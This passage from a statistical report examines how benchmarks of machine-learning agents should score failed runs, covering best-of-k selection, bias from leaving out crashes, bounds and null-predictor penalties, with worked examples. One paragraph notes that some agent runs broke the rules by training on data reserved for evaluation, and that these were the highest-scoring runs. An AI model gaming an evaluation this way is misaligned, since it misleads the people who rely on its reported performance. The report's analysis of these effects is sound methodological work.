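If the range includes zero, the data do not show which agent is more reliable. Subtracting one agent's rate from the other's removes much of the effect of task difficulty, because a hard task usually lowers both rates. The method still needs a reasonable number of tasks. Bowyer and colleagues found that bootstrap intervals are too narrow in small samples. *Benchmarking is Limited in Reinforcement Learning Research* (2024), an earlier paper on agents that learn by trial and error, reached a similar conclusion about repeated runs and called for at least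 100 per algorithm and environment.

Resampling tasks suits a claim about machine-learning work in general, because the benchmark's tasks are only a sample of that work. For a claim about these exact tasks, only random variation between runs matters. Bjarnason and colleagues measured this variation by repeating their whole 500-task benchmark ten times. The success rate typically had a standard deviation of 1.5 points across repetitions. Detecting a two-point improvement would take nine repetitions per agent, and detecting a one-point improvement would take 36. A benchmark with 75 tasks of similar difficulty would have almost seven times the variance, so three repetitions, the minimum in MLE-bench's guidance, would reliably detect only differences of about nine points or more. Agents with success rates close to 100% need fewer repetitions because their results vary less.

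### Why the best of several runs rewards reliability

Some papers report an agent's best score from *k* runs. A failed run is never the best one, but it still lowers the expected best score because it removes one chance of a high score. If scores follow a normal distribution, the expected best score is the mean with one valid run, 0.56 standard deviations above the mean with two, and 1.16 above it with five.

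Suppose two agents build equally good models on average, with the same spread, and each runs five times. The first has five valid runs and the second has two. The first agent's best score will be 0.6 standard deviations higher on average, so a reader who sees only the best scores will conclude that it builds better models.

That difference is large compared with real gaps between agents. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka scored each flight-delay model by the probability that it ranks a late flight above a punctual one. In an experiment with 312 runs, the scores of identical runs typically had a standard deviation of 0.0107, so 0.6 standard deviations is about 0.0064. The widest gap between two frameworks using the same language model was 0.0053, so three extra valid runs would have made more difference than the choice of framework.

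They also calculated the exact effect of keeping the best run when some fail. Put an agent's *n* observed runs in order, with the *m* unusable ones at the bottom. If someone draws *k* runs at random, with replacement, all of them are unusable with probability (*m*/*n*)ᵏ. The best draw is the usable run in place *r*, counting up from the worst usable one, with probability

((*m* + *r*)/*n*)ᵏ − ((*m* + *r* − 1)/*n*)ᵏ.

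The first term is the probability that no draw is above that run, and the second is the probability that every draw is below it. Compared with a single run, the median score of the program kept rose by 0.0081 with three runs, 0.0114 with five and 0.0136 with ten. Most of the benefit came from avoiding bad results, since going from one run to ten raised the 5th percentile by 0.0240 and the 95th by only 0.0076. This measure is useful for someone who will make several runs and keep the best, provided that *k* counts every run and not just the usable ones.

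Researchers must also choose the best run using different data from the data used for the final score. In the February version of FML-bench, Zou and colleagues took the best test result over all steps and all three runs. The AI Scientist's score on each task was therefore the best of roughly 250 valid results, and Claude Code's was the best of about 17. The steps within a run are not independent, so the normal-distribution figures don't apply directly, but having more results still favors The AI Scientist. In the May version, they selected the best code on validation data, tested it once, and averaged the three runs.

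Picking the highest-scoring run also tends to pick one that broke the rules. Ten of the 312 flight-delay runs broke them, for example by training on data reserved for evaluation, and those ten included the seven highest-scoring runs. Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka removed all ten before choosing the best run.

Averaging avoids the advantage that extra valid runs give, but an average of only a few runs is still a noisy way to rank agents. When Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka compared frameworks on the same language model using the mean of three rule-abiding runs each, the weaker framework came out ahead in 28% to 44% of all possible draws of runs.

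## How can accuracy on completed tasks mislead a comparison?

The score on valid runs leaves out every run in which an agent failed. If an agent tends to fail on tasks where good scores are hard to get, leaving out those failures raises its average, and it can appear to build better models than an agent that completed every task. Comparing two agents only on tasks that both completed removes much of this bias, but it also excludes the tasks on which they differ most.

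### Agentomics-ML and its competitors

In June 2025, Martinek and colleagues compared their agent, Agentomics-ML, with other ways of getting a language model to build a classifier from genetic data. For five of the six datasets, the classifier has to recognise DNA sequences with a particular function, such as promoters, where a cell starts reading a gene, or enhancers, which increase a gene's activity. These five are scored by accuracy. For the sixth, AGO2, the classifier has to predict whether two RNA sequences bind. Neither sequence is informative on its own, and one varies in length. AGO2 is scored by average precision, which is higher when the classifier ranks pairs that bind above pairs that don't.

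Each method had five runs per dataset, or 30 in total. In the simplest method, tested with seven models, a language model received one prompt and returned one script, which it couldn't run or fix. Martinek and colleagues also ran AIDE with GPT-4.1. They ran Data Interpreter, which divides a problem into a graph of smaller tasks, with six models. Agentomics-ML, which also used GPT-4.1, works through a fixed series of steps, from exploring the data to writing an inference script. When a step produces files, the system's software checks them, for instance by running the inference script on dummy data, and the agent can't move on until the check passes.

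The same language model, GPT-4.1, produced a working program in 1 of 30 runs from a single prompt, 3 with AIDE, 5 with Data Interpreter and 28 with Agentomics-ML. The best single-prompt model, o4-mini, succeeded in 17 runs. Agentomics-ML was the only method to succeed on AGO2, in all five of its runs, compared with none of the other methods' 70. A version of Agentomics-ML that got no feedback between rounds had identical success rates, so its reliability probably comes from the checks.

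Martinek and colleagues tested their own system, Agentomics-ML, against competitors that ran on default settings and might have done better with more careful configuration. But they had developed Agentomics-ML on only one of the six datasets, the promoter dataset, and that was the only one on which it ever failed.

Their accuracy tables show "N/A" wherever a method had no working run on a dataset. The table below gives the mean accuracies for AIDE and Agentomics-ML on the five DNA datasets. The "other methods" column counts working runs for all 14 combinations of method and language model apart from Agentomics-ML, including AIDE.

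| Dataset | Working runs, other methods | Working runs, AIDE | Mean accuracy, AIDE | Working runs, Agentomics-ML | Mean accuracy, Agentomics-ML |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Human promoters (NTP) | 16 of 70 | 2 of 5 | 0.905 | 3 of 5 | 0.899 |
| Human enhancers, Ensembl (HEE) | 13 of 70 | 0 of 5 | N/A | 5 of 5 | 0.827 |
| Human open chromatin (OCRE) | 12 of 70 | 1 of 5 | 0.757 | 5 of 5 | 0.787 |
| Human enhancers, Cohn (HEC) | 7 of 70 | 0 of 5 | N/A | 5 of 5 | 0.729 |
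| Fruit fly enhancers (DE) | 12 of 70 | 0 of 5 | N/A | 5 of 5 | 0.715 |
| Average of the available means (calculated here) | | | 0.831 | | 0.791 |

The published means evidently cover only valid runs. AIDE's published mean on the promoters is 0.905. The better of its two valid runs scored 0.920, so if the three failed runs had counted as zero, the mean would have been at most 0.368.

On the two datasets that both agents completed, Agentomics-ML leads AIDE by 0.843 to 0.831. The column averages in the last row nevertheless put AIDE ahead by 0.040, because Agentomics-ML's average also includes three datasets on which AIDE has no score. Agentomics-ML averaged only 0.757 on those three, which lowers its overall average by 0.052, more than its 0.012 lead on the shared datasets.

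Failures also make comparisons within one dataset unreliable. On the promoters dataset, AIDE has a higher mean than Agentomics-ML (0.905 against 0.899) but a lower best run (0.920 against 0.925). The gap in means is much smaller than its standard error of about 0.02, and Agentomics-ML has an advantage in the comparison of best runs because it had three valid runs and AIDE had two. On the Ensembl enhancers dataset, Claude 3.7 Sonnet with a single prompt has a higher mean than Agentomics-ML (0.864 against 0.827), but Claude's figure is the score of one working run and excludes four failed ones.

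### Why failures can raise an average

In the table, the other methods produced working runs most often on the promoters, where Agentomics-ML had its highest accuracy, and next most often on the Ensembl enhancers, where it had its second highest. The fruit fly data don't fit this pattern, and five datasets are too few to establish it. But the AutoML Benchmark, a comparison of nine automated machine-learning systems, also found that failures depend on the properties of the dataset.

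Such a link is plausible because the same problem can cause both crashes and low accuracy. Sequences of varying length can crash code that assumes a fixed length, and they are also harder to represent in a form a model can learn from. An agent that misunderstands the data is more likely to write code that crashes, and more likely to build a poor model when the code does run.

The size of the resulting bias follows from the definitions of V and *p* given earlier. Let Y\* be the score that a run would have received if its code had worked. For a valid run, Y\* is the actual score. The score on valid runs, *m*, is the average of V × Y\* divided by *p*, and the covariance of V and Y\* is the average of V × Y\* minus *p* times the average of Y\*. It follows that

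*m* − (average of Y\*) = Cov(V, Y\*) / *p*.

If success and quality are unrelated, the covariance is zero and *m* is correct on average. If runs are more likely to succeed when they would also score well, *m* is too high. Because the covariance is divided by *p*, the same covariance produces a much larger error at a success rate of 10% than at 90%.

Suppose half of a benchmark's tasks are easy and half are hard. Agent C's working code scores 0.90 on easy tasks and 0.60 on hard ones, but C produces working code in 90% of easy runs and only 10% of hard ones. It averages 0.87 on valid runs, although it would average 0.75 if all its code worked. Agent D's code always works and scores 0.92 on easy tasks and 0.65 on hard ones, an average of 0.785. D builds better models on both kinds of task and is more reliable, yet C scores 0.085 higher on valid runs.

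The same bias occurs in medical research. *Missing data approaches in longitudinal studies of aging* reports that leaving out people who died from an analysis of frailty in older people increased the proportion whose frailty appeared to improve over time.

### Three kinds of missing result

Statisticians classify missing results by what affects the chance that a result is missing. Researchers can use this classification to identify which corrections could work.

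- Results are **missing completely at random** if the chance of failure has nothing to do with the task or with the score the run would have received. A power cut that stops a tenth of all runs is an example. The remaining runs are a fair sample, so the score on valid runs is still correct on average, though less precise.
- Results are **missing at random**, a confusing name, if the chance of failure depends only on things the researcher can observe. An agent might fail more often on image tasks than on tables, but among the image tasks its failures would be unrelated to the score it would have received.
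- Results are **missing not at random** if failure depends on the unseen score even after the researcher has taken all the observed features into account.

When results are missing at random, reweighting can remove the bias. For Agent C, a researcher would average the valid runs on easy and hard tasks separately, then give the two averages equal weight because the benchmark has as many easy tasks as hard ones. The result is 0.75, the correct figure. But this method needs at least one valid run in every group, and AIDE had none on three of the DNA datasets, so there are no results to reweight for those datasets.

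Results that are missing not at random are harder to deal with because the bias can go in either direction. An agent may run out of memory when it tries a large neural network but finish when it uses a simple linear model. If the network would have scored higher, the valid runs understate how good the agent's ideas are. They overstate it if the agent crashes mainly when it has misunderstood the data. The benchmark results don't show which case applies because failed runs have no scores.

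Leaving failed runs out of a dataset's mean is equivalent to giving each one the average score of the successful runs. Nießl, Herrmann and colleagues (2021), in *Over-optimism in benchmark studies and the multiplicity of design and analysis options*, include this substitution among four possible ways to fill gaps in benchmark results. An "N/A" table therefore rests on an unstated assumption about failed runs, such as that AIDE's three failures on the promoters dataset would have averaged 0.905.

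### Comparing only the tasks that both agents completed

The most obvious fix is to drop every task that either agent failed. Agentomics-ML then leads 0.843 to 0.831, and the comparison is fair in that both averages cover the same datasets.

An invented example in Wünsch, Herrmann and colleagues (2024), in *Rethinking the handling of method failure in comparison studies*, shows how much difference this can make. Three methods attempt four datasets, and two of them fail once:

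| | Dataset 1 | Dataset 2 | Dataset 3 | Dataset 4 | Average of valid results | Average on datasets 1 and 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Method 1 | 0.85 | 0.90 | failed | 0.78 | 0.843 | 0.875 |
| Method 2 | 0.88 | 0.91 | 0.80 | 0.76 | 0.838 | 0.895 |
| Method 3 | 0.87 | 0.86 | 0.82 | failed | 0.850 | 0.865 |

Wünsch and colleagues give question marks instead of averages for Methods 1 and 3. If those averages are calculated from the valid results, Method 3 ranks first and Method 2 last. On the two datasets that all three methods completed, the ranking is reversed. Method 2 is last in the first ranking only because it completed both difficult datasets.

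The datasets on which both agents produced a working program may be a poor sample of the work that users care about. For AIDE and Agentomics-ML, comparing only these datasets leaves out AGO2 and three of the DNA datasets, where Agentomics-ML succeeded in all 20 runs and AIDE in none. In the comparison that remains, accuracy differs by 0.012, and AIDE has only three working runs. Someone who saw only that comparison would conclude that the two agents are about equally useful.

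The set of shared tasks also shrinks as more agents are compared. In the 2025 study, no dataset had a working program from every method, so there is no shared dataset on which to compare them all. Researchers can compare agents two at a time instead, but each pair has its own set of tasks, and the results may not fit into a single ranking.

Dropping tasks can change the verdict even on a method that never fails. In *Handling Missingness, Failures, and Non-Convergence in Simulation Studies*, Pawel, Bartoš and colleagues (2024) reanalysed an experiment that tested seven statistical methods on artificial datasets. The methods combine the results of many studies, and most of them try to correct for journals' tendency to publish positive findings. In one set of conditions the true effect was zero, so a good method should have reported an effect in no more than about 5% of datasets. Standard random-effects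 analysis, which always gave an answer, reported one in about 2%, so it looked too cautious. When Pawel and colleagues kept only the 21% of datasets on which all seven methods worked, its false-alarm rate rose to about 7%, which made it look too lenient instead.

The reason is that two of the other methods need statistically significant findings as input. They failed on datasets that had too few, which were also the ones least likely to produce a false alarm. Removing those datasets left a misleading sample for all seven methods. In most of the conditions that Pawel and colleagues examined, the choice made little difference to the conclusions, but a researcher can't tell whether it matters without doing the calculation both ways. Among the 81 simulation studies in their review that gave some account of how they handled failures, 35 left out only the failing method's results and nine dropped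 the whole dataset for every method.

### Worst-case and best-case bounds

Another approach is to calculate the range of average accuracies an agent could have had if no run had failed. Accuracy lies between 0 and 1, so scoring every failed run as 0 gives the lowest possible average, and scoring them all as 1 gives the highest. This requires no assumption about why runs failed.

On the five DNA datasets, AIDE had 3 valid runs out of 25, and Agentomics-ML had 23. The bounds, calculated from the published means with equal weight for each run, are 0.10 to 0.98 for AIDE and 0.72 to 0.80 for Agentomics-ML. Agentomics-ML's range lies inside AIDE's, so we can't tell from the data alone which agent would have built better models if all the code had worked.

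The width of each range equals the share of runs that failed, 0.88 for AIDE and 0.08 for Agentomics-ML. More realistic limits narrow the ranges, but they still overlap. If each failed run would have scored between 0.5 and the best result reported for its dataset by any method, including models built by human experts, AIDE's range becomes 0.54 to 0.83 and Agentomics-ML's becomes 0.76 to 0.80.

Bounds are more useful when fewer runs fail. Martinek, Gariboldi and colleagues (2026), in *Agentomics*, tested a later version of the system on 20 biomedical datasets, with three eight-hour runs on each. All 60 runs produced a working solution. The researchers scored each agent's model by the percentage of entries it beat on a leaderboard of human-made models. Beside the other agents' scores, they print the share of runs that produced predictions, and they state that the scores come only from successful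 runs. The table shows three of the agents in two domains, with bounds calculated from the published figures, assuming that every run has equal weight. Biomni is an agent designed for biomedical research.

| Domain | Agent | Runs with predictions | Leaderboard score, successful runs | If failed runs beat no entries | If failed runs beat every entry |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Protein engineering | Agentomics | 100% | 75.9 | 75.9 | 75.9 |
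| Protein engineering | AIDE | 75.0% | 36.0 | 27.0 | 52.0 |
| Protein engineering | Biomni | 100% | 29.9 | 29.9 | 29.9 |
| Drug discovery | Agentomics | 100% | 34.3 | 34.3 | 34.3 |
| Drug discovery | AIDE | 80.6% | 31.1 | 25.0 | 44.4 |
| Drug discovery | Biomni | 100% | 32.6 | 32.6 | 32.6 |

In protein engineering, Agentomics beats AIDE whatever AIDE's failed runs might have scored, because even AIDE's best case is below 75.9. AIDE leads Biomni by six points on successful runs, but it falls behind if its failed runs would have beaten fewer than about 12% of the leaderboard entries.

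In drug discovery, the bounds for AIDE include the scores of both other agents. But to match Agentomics, AIDE's failed runs would have had to beat about 48% of the entries on average, and its successful runs beat only 31%. That could happen if AIDE crashed mainly on its best ideas or on tasks with weak leaderboards. Otherwise, the ranking is unlikely to change. The score that failed runs would have needed is often more informative than the bounds, because a reader can judge whether it is plausible.

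These calculations account only for failed runs. The published scores have standard errors of 5 to 11 points, so the order of AIDE and Biomni would be doubtful even if no run had failed. Martinek and colleagues also took the AIDE and Biomni results in these two domains from an earlier benchmark, BioML-bench, so differences between language models may explain part of Agentomics's lead.

AIDE's success rate was 10% in the 2025 study and at least 75% in the later table. These rates don't show how much AIDE improved, because the tasks differ and the earlier study required a working inference script, while runs in the later table only had to produce predictions.

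### A missing score or no score at all

The bounds and the three kinds of missingness rely on Y\*, the score that a failed run would have received if its code had worked. For some gaps in a results table, such a score clearly exists. *Towards More Robust NLP System Evaluation* (2023) deals with language benchmarks in which some systems have no score on a task because running them would cost too much. Paying for those runs would fill the gaps.

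When a method fails, Wünsch and colleagues call the resulting values "undefined" rather than "missing", and they conclude that the usual ways of handling missing data, such as discarding datasets or filling in values, are inappropriate in most cases. They make a partial exception for methods that run out of time or memory, because more computing power would reveal a definite result. A training job that needs ten hours and stops after nine would have a definite score if it finished, although that score may be irrelevant to a benchmark that sets a time limit. A script that crashes because it can't handle sequences of different lengths has no such score, because one programmer might fix it by cutting the sequences to the same length and another by choosing a different kind of model, and the two programs would score differently.

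Medical statisticians have worked on this problem for decades under the name **truncation by death**. In a trial that measures quality of life after eight weeks, some patients don't return the questionnaire and others have died. *Causal Inference with Truncation-by-Death and Unmeasured Confounding* (2021) explains that patients who don't return the questionnaire have a quality of life that nobody recorded, while for patients who have died, quality of life is undefined.

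Pham, Kahan and colleagues (2025), in *Estimating treatment effects in trials with outcome data truncated by death*, apply four approaches from international guidance on clinical trials to a study of 686 cancer patients. The patients received either a single dose of radiotherapy or several. Each approach answers a different question, and each has an equivalent for agents:

| Approach | Question about patients | Equivalent question about agents |
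|---|---|---|
| Hypothetical | What would quality of life have been if nobody had died? | How good would the models have been if all the code had worked? |
| Composite | What is the average if a patient who died counts as 0? | What is the average if a failed run gets a fixed score? |
| While alive | What was quality of life before death? | How good was the last working model before the run broke down? |
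| Principal stratum | What is the effect on patients who would survive under either treatment? | Which agent does better where both would succeed? |

The hypothetical approach estimates what the model would have scored had the code worked, while the composite approach values a run with no product by what it is worth to the person who wanted the model. The word "missing" tends to blur this distinction, though the two approaches can give very different results. If AIDE's 22 failed runs on the DNA datasets had matched the average of Agentomics-ML on the same datasets, the two agents would have tied at 0.79. Nothing in the results rules that out, so they give little reason to think that AIDE designs worse models. But a biologist who needed a working classifier would have received one in 3 of 25 runs from AIDE and in 23 of 25 from Agentomics-ML.

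Pham and colleagues doubt that asking what would have happened if cancer patients had not died is a well-defined question, since it is unclear how anyone would have prevented the deaths. Asking how an agent's failed run would have scored if its program had worked is easier to defend, because a programmer can often repair the code. Answering it still requires a rule about who makes the repair and how much they may change.

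The composite approach always gives a definite answer, but *Matching methods for truncation by death problems* (2021) points out that it mixes the effect on survival with the effect on the outcome. A low penalized score could come from bad models or from frequent crashes. Pham and colleagues add that changing the value assigned to death changes the question, so results that use different values do not estimate the same quantity. The same is true of *f*, the value that a benchmark enters for a failed run.

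A while-alive score would suit agents that have a good model after three hours and then break it while trying to improve it. The evaluation software would have to save working versions during the run. A run that never produced a working program would still have no score. Pham and colleagues had the same problem with patients who died before completing any questionnaire after treatment, and they left those patients out of this part of the analysis.

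The principal stratum approach corresponds to the comparison on shared tasks. *Identification and Estimation of Causal Effects with Outcomes Truncated by Death* (2016) traces it to a 1986 proposal by the statistician James Robins to study only people who would survive under either treatment. Researchers running a trial can't identify these people because they see each patient's result under only one treatment. Without further assumptions, they can only put bounds on the effect. Benchmarks have an advantage because both agents can attempt every task. But luck can affect which tasks count as shared. AIDE succeeded on the open chromatin data in only one run out of five, and with a few more runs it might have succeeded on the fruit fly data too.

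In the radiotherapy trial, all four approaches led to the same conclusion. The estimated difference between the treatments ranged from about 3 to 4 points on a 100-point scale, and every confidence interval included zero. By week eight, 38% of patients had died in one group and 40% in the other. Pham and colleagues explain that a simple comparison of survivors is valid if treatment has no effect on who dies, and that similar death rates support this assumption. The equivalent check for agents is to compare their success rates. AIDE and Agentomics-ML fail this check, with success rates of 10% and 93.3%. Two agents with equal success rates could still fail on different tasks, so the check should also compare success rates on each task.

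### When the score on valid runs is the right measure

The score on valid runs is a reasonable guide for someone who will repair broken code. A data scientist using an agent as an assistant may need a minute to correct a column heading or a file path, and will then care mostly about the quality of the model. But the score is accurate for this purpose only if the failed runs contained ideas as good as those in the successful ones. A researcher can check this by repairing a sample of failed programs under a fixed rule, such as 15 minutes of work and no change to the choice of model, and scoring the results.

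The score on valid runs also suits a user who can run the agent again. If each run on a task works with probability *p*, independently of the others, the user will need 1/*p* runs on average to get a working model, and the expected quality of that model is the agent's score on valid runs for that task. At AIDE's observed rate of 40% on the promoters, that means two or three runs. This reasoning applies to one task at a time, so it does not justify averaging each agent's scores over a different set of tasks. On AGO2, where AIDE failed all five runs, the user might never get a working model.

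Developers may want the score on valid runs for diagnosis. If an agent builds good models but often fails to save a preprocessing step, its developers need to fix how it handles files, and they could not learn this from a penalized score alone. The most useful table for this purpose gives the success rate and the score on valid runs separately for each task, with the number of valid runs beside each score.

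Leaving out failed runs hardly changes an average when almost every run succeeds. For a metric between 0 and 1, the change can't exceed the share of runs that failed. At a success rate of 99%, it is at most 0.01, but that is still twice the widest gap that Ariño de la Rubia and Pafka found between two frameworks using the same language model.

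## What score should a failed run receive?

For most benchmarks, the best default score for a failed run is the score a null predictor would get on the same task. A null predictor ignores the inputs and gives the same answer for every example, such as the class frequencies or the average value in the training data. Anyone can produce these predictions in seconds, so their score is a fair measure of what users have when an agent delivers nothing. With this default, an agent also gains nothing by submitting a worthless file just to avoid a failure. Benchmarks use several other values, and some let an agent score higher by failing than by submitting a working model.

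### The available values

Statisticians call it imputation when they fill a gap in their data with a chosen value. Researchers usually handle a failed run in one of five ways:

| Rule | Value entered | Assumption |
|---|---|---|
| Leave the run out | In effect, the average of the agent's valid runs | The failed run would have gone as well as the others |
| Zero | 0 on the benchmark's scale | A score of 0 means a worthless result on every task |
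| Null predictor | The score for predicting the class frequencies or the mean | Without a working model, the user can only guess |
| Simple trained baseline | The score of a standard model, such as a random forest | Someone trains that model in the agent's place, at no cost |
| Fixed penalty | A chosen number, such as −1 | Every failure is equally bad, whatever the task |

The choice is easy when an agent can only pass or fail each task. *SpatialBench* (2025), which tests agents on the analysis of biological data, counts a crash as a failed test. Its evaluation software also compares each run with a complete reference run and adds a failure for every missing test, so that crashed tests can't drop out of the average. *AGIBenchmark* (2026) likewise treats a run that exhausts its budget as an observed failure rather than a missing value.

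The choice is harder when scores vary continuously, and some researchers report two versions of their results. *InnoGym* (2025) excludes tasks for which an agent had no valid solution from its main averages. A second analysis, described as pessimistic, scores those tasks as −1, the lowest possible value of the benchmark's performance ratio.

### Zero means different things on different scales

On a task with two equally common classes, random guessing has an accuracy of 0.5. An accuracy of zero is much worse, because it means getting every example wrong. When one class is rare, always predicting the other class scores even higher than 0.5. In one hospital dataset, about 11% of stays lead to a readmission within 30 days, so predicting "no readmission" every time is about 89% accurate. On an error metric, such as the average size of the prediction errors, zero is a perfect score.

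Le and colleagues faced this problem when they averaged scores across competitions with different metrics. They left scores between 0 and 1, such as accuracy, unchanged. They converted an error or loss *L* to e^(−*L*), and a score *s* between −1 and 1 to (*s* + 1)/2. They gave failed runs a score of 0.

Under these rules, a null predictor's score depends on the metric:

- It scores 0.5 on the area under the ROC curve (AUC), which is the probability that a model ranks a random positive example above a random negative one.
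- It also scores 0.5 on agreement measures such as Cohen's kappa, where chance agreement is 0 on the original scale.
- On log loss, which penalises confident wrong predictions, it scores 0.5 with two equally common classes but only 0.1 with ten.
- On errors measured in dollars, the result depends on the units. An average error of $20 becomes e^(−20), which is almost exactly zero. The same error written as 0.02 thousand dollars becomes 0.98.

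A failed run therefore loses at least half a point on an AUC task but may lose nothing on a task scored in dollars, where a good model can also score almost zero.

The score given to failed runs can have a large effect on rankings. Le and colleagues compared their system, iML, with four others on 16 recent Kaggle competitions. AutoGluon is a conventional automated machine-learning program, and the rest use language models. The last two columns below were calculated for this report from the published task scores.

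| System | Tasks with a valid submission | Average, failures scored 0 | Average, failures left out | Average, failures scored 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| iML | 15 of 16 | 0.54 | 0.58 | 0.57 |
| AutoGluon | 11 of 16 | 0.39 | 0.57 | 0.55 |
| MLE-STAR | 11 of 16 | 0.36 | 0.52 | 0.51 |
| AutoML-Agent | 5 of 16 | 0.20 | 0.65 | 0.55 |
| MLZero | 7 of 16 | 0.19 | 0.44 | 0.48 |

AutoML-Agent failed on 11 tasks. It ranks first if failures are left out, but only because its average then covers just the five tasks it completed. On those same five tasks, iML averaged 0.73 and AutoML-Agent 0.65. If each failure instead scores 0.5, roughly what guessing earns on several of these metrics, AutoML-Agent rises from fourth place to level with AutoGluon in second. iML stays first for any failure score below 0.54, but the size of its lead depends on the score chosen. It leads AutoML-Agent by 0.34 under the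 published rule, which scores failures as zero, and by about 0.02 when failures score 0.5.

### The AutoML Benchmark's case for the null predictor

The fullest argument for using the null predictor comes from the AutoML Benchmark, which tests automated machine-learning programs that work without a language model. In *AMLB*, Gijsbers, Bueno and colleagues (2022) compared nine of these programs on 71 classification and 33 regression tasks. They divided each dataset into ten parts, called folds, and ran each program ten times, holding out a different fold for testing each time. They set each program's search limit to one or four hours and allowed an extra hour that was not included in its settings. Some runs crashed or exceeded even the extended limit, which left gaps in the results.

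Gijsbers and colleagues considered and rejected three ways to handle the gaps:

1. **Leave them out.** Failures were linked to properties of the dataset, such as its size and how unequal its classes were. These properties may also make a task harder, which would bias the averages. The researchers criticise an earlier comparison on nearly 300 datasets for this reason. Its time limit was chosen so that most programs returned a result on at least 70% of the datasets.
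2. **Use the same program's average on the other folds.** This has the same bias, and gives no answer when a program fails on all ten folds.
3. **Use a random forest**, a standard model that averages many decision trees. A program could in principle keep one as a backup. But training a forest of the size they used takes a long time on large datasets, so programs that crashed would get the benefit of work they had not done. Many crashes also killed the program outright, so it could not have switched to a backup.

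They instead give a failed run the null predictor's score. They call this rule "very penalizing" because working programs usually score far better. But they consider it fairer to reliable programs and hope it will encourage developers to make their programs more robust.

One of their results shows how much the choice matters. With a four-hour limit, the program FLAML failed on nine of the ten folds of the Yolanda dataset. Its typical prediction error on the remaining fold was 8.6, where lower is better. The program GAMA completed all ten folds with an average error of 9.2. Leaving out the failures puts FLAML ahead of GAMA based on a single fold. Replacing each failure with a random forest's error of 9.1 gives FLAML an average of about 9.05, which is still better than GAMA's. Replacing each failure with the null predictor's error of 12 raises FLAML's average to about 11.7, and GAMA wins. This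 report calculated the 9.05 and 11.7 averages from rounded figures.

### Does the argument hold?

The recorded causes support the claim that failures are not random. Most programs failed mainly because they ran out of memory or time, and Gijsbers and colleagues identify dataset size as the main cause overall. Class imbalance also caused failures. Three programs crashed on two small datasets that each had a class with only five examples, but only on folds where one of the five was held out for testing, leaving four for training. The researchers suspect that these programs split the training data into five parts by default, so at least one part had no example of the rare class.

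This explanation fits MLJAR less well. In the mode meant for competitions, MLJAR had 284 coding errors, more than twice as many as any other program. Variations of three errors caused 256 of these failures, and in all three the names of the data columns did not match those that a later step expected. Such a mismatch has no obvious connection with how hard a dataset is to predict. Gijsbers and colleagues guess that the fault lies in how MLJAR combines several models, because these errors never appeared in its other mode.

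The case for the null predictor holds even without that connection. If MLJAR's bug occurred at random, leaving out the failures would cause no bias, but a user who hit the bug would still have no model. Gijsbers and colleagues cite the bias as a reason not to leave failures out, but their stronger reason is that the average should reflect what each program delivers.

The researchers made one exception, for a version of AutoGluon that crashed on some tasks because of a bug its developers later fixed. They replaced those crashes with the results of a nearly identical version, after checking that the repaired program performed about as well. These results are probably accurate estimates of what the failed runs would have scored. But AutoGluon's average is now partly an estimate of how it would have done without the bug, while MLJAR's average still includes the effects of three bugs.

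The size of the penalty also depends on the dataset. In a regression task that predicts how widely people will share news articles, the null predictor's typical error is about 11,000 and most programs do no better, so a failed run receives almost no penalty. On a dataset of Brazilian house prices, the null predictor's error is about 12,000 and the program LightAutoML has an error of 3.9, so the penalty is extremely large. This difference is reasonable, since users lose little when a program fails on a task where nobody can predict much.

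A failure can also score higher than a working model, which is less reasonable. AutoGluon's most accurate version ranked first in almost every setting, but its average error on the news articles with a four-hour limit was 4.1 million. It completed all ten folds, but would have scored far better under the null-predictor rule if it had crashed on all of them. MLJAR's average error on the house prices was about 110 billion. A model can therefore score worse than the null predictor, and when the error metric has no upper limit, one very bad model can raise the average error more than any number of crashes. Gijsbers and colleagues limit this effect by comparing average ranks, which do not reflect the size of an error.

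### Four rules applied to the same agent

In October 2026, Zhou and colleagues published Auto-MD-bench results with and without failed runs. They gave four agents 15 medical prediction tasks, such as predicting deaths in intensive care or the start of sepsis. Each agent used the language model Qwen3.8 Flash and had three 12-hour runs per task, for a total of 45 runs per agent.

To average different metrics, they converted each raw score *m* to a normalized score

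(*m* − *m*₀) / (1 − *m*₀),

where *m*₀ is the score of the null predictions. It is 0.5 for AUC, so an AUC of 0.75 becomes 0.5. Results below zero count as zero. On this scale, a failed run that scores zero gets exactly the null predictor's score, unlike a zero in iML's average.

Three agents made a valid submission in all 45 runs. Codex averaged 0.517, Autoresearch 0.518 and AIDE 0.474. The fourth, AI Scientist v2, had 12 invalid runs, all because of malformed files. Five had the wrong columns for survival predictions, five had the wrong rows for hourly predictions, and two had incorrect patient or hospital-stay identifiers. Every agent had received a program that checks file formats.

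AI Scientist v2 scores 0.355 if the invalid runs count as zero, and 0.467 if they are left out. Both averages give every task equal weight, and AIDE is ahead in both. But there are other ways to leave out failures or fill them in, and some of them reverse the order:

| Treatment of the 12 invalid runs | AI Scientist v2 | AIDE |
|---|---|---|
| Score them zero, equal to the null predictor | 0.355 | 0.474 |
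| Leave them out, average within each task, then across tasks | 0.467 | 0.474 |
| Leave them out and pool the 33 valid runs | 0.484 (calculated here) | 0.474 |
| Enter the score of a simple trained model for that task | 0.477 (calculated here) | 0.474 |

The calculated figures use rounded task scores, and the smallest differences in the table mean little. AIDE's average had a standard deviation of 0.032 across its three repetitions, and AI Scientist v2's penalized average had a standard deviation of 0.064. The two agents' scores differ by more than these standard deviations only under the first rule.

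Pooling puts AI Scientist v2 ahead because it gives less weight to the tasks on which that agent often failed. On the three sepsis tasks, only four of the agent's nine runs were valid, and its average score was about 0.18. Those tasks make up a fifth of the benchmark but only an eighth of the agent's valid runs. Weighting AIDE's task scores the same way raises its average to 0.488 and puts it ahead again.

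The penalized score can be split to show this effect. Multiplying the success rate by the average task score gives 0.733 × 0.467, or about 0.342. The published score is 0.355, and the remaining 0.013 is the covariance between the success rate on a task and the score on that task:

0.355 = 0.733 × 0.467 + 0.013.

The covariance is positive because AI Scientist v2 tended to fail on tasks where its working models also scored poorly. A zero lowers the score less on those tasks, so the agent's penalized score is slightly higher than if it had failed equally often on every task. The same link inflates the pooled average by 0.017 (0.013 divided by the success rate), from 0.467 to 0.484. One exception is a cancer survival task, where the agent failed two of three runs but scored well on the valid one. Two of the three sepsis scores also come from a single valid run, so another set of repetitions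 could give a different covariance.

AI Scientist v2 would have tied AIDE if its invalid runs had averaged about 0.45, close to the 0.467 it averaged on valid tasks. Its invalid runs would have needed to average 0.61 to tie Codex. The choice of scoring rule therefore affects third and fourth place but is very unlikely to affect first place.

### Could the user fall back on a simple model?

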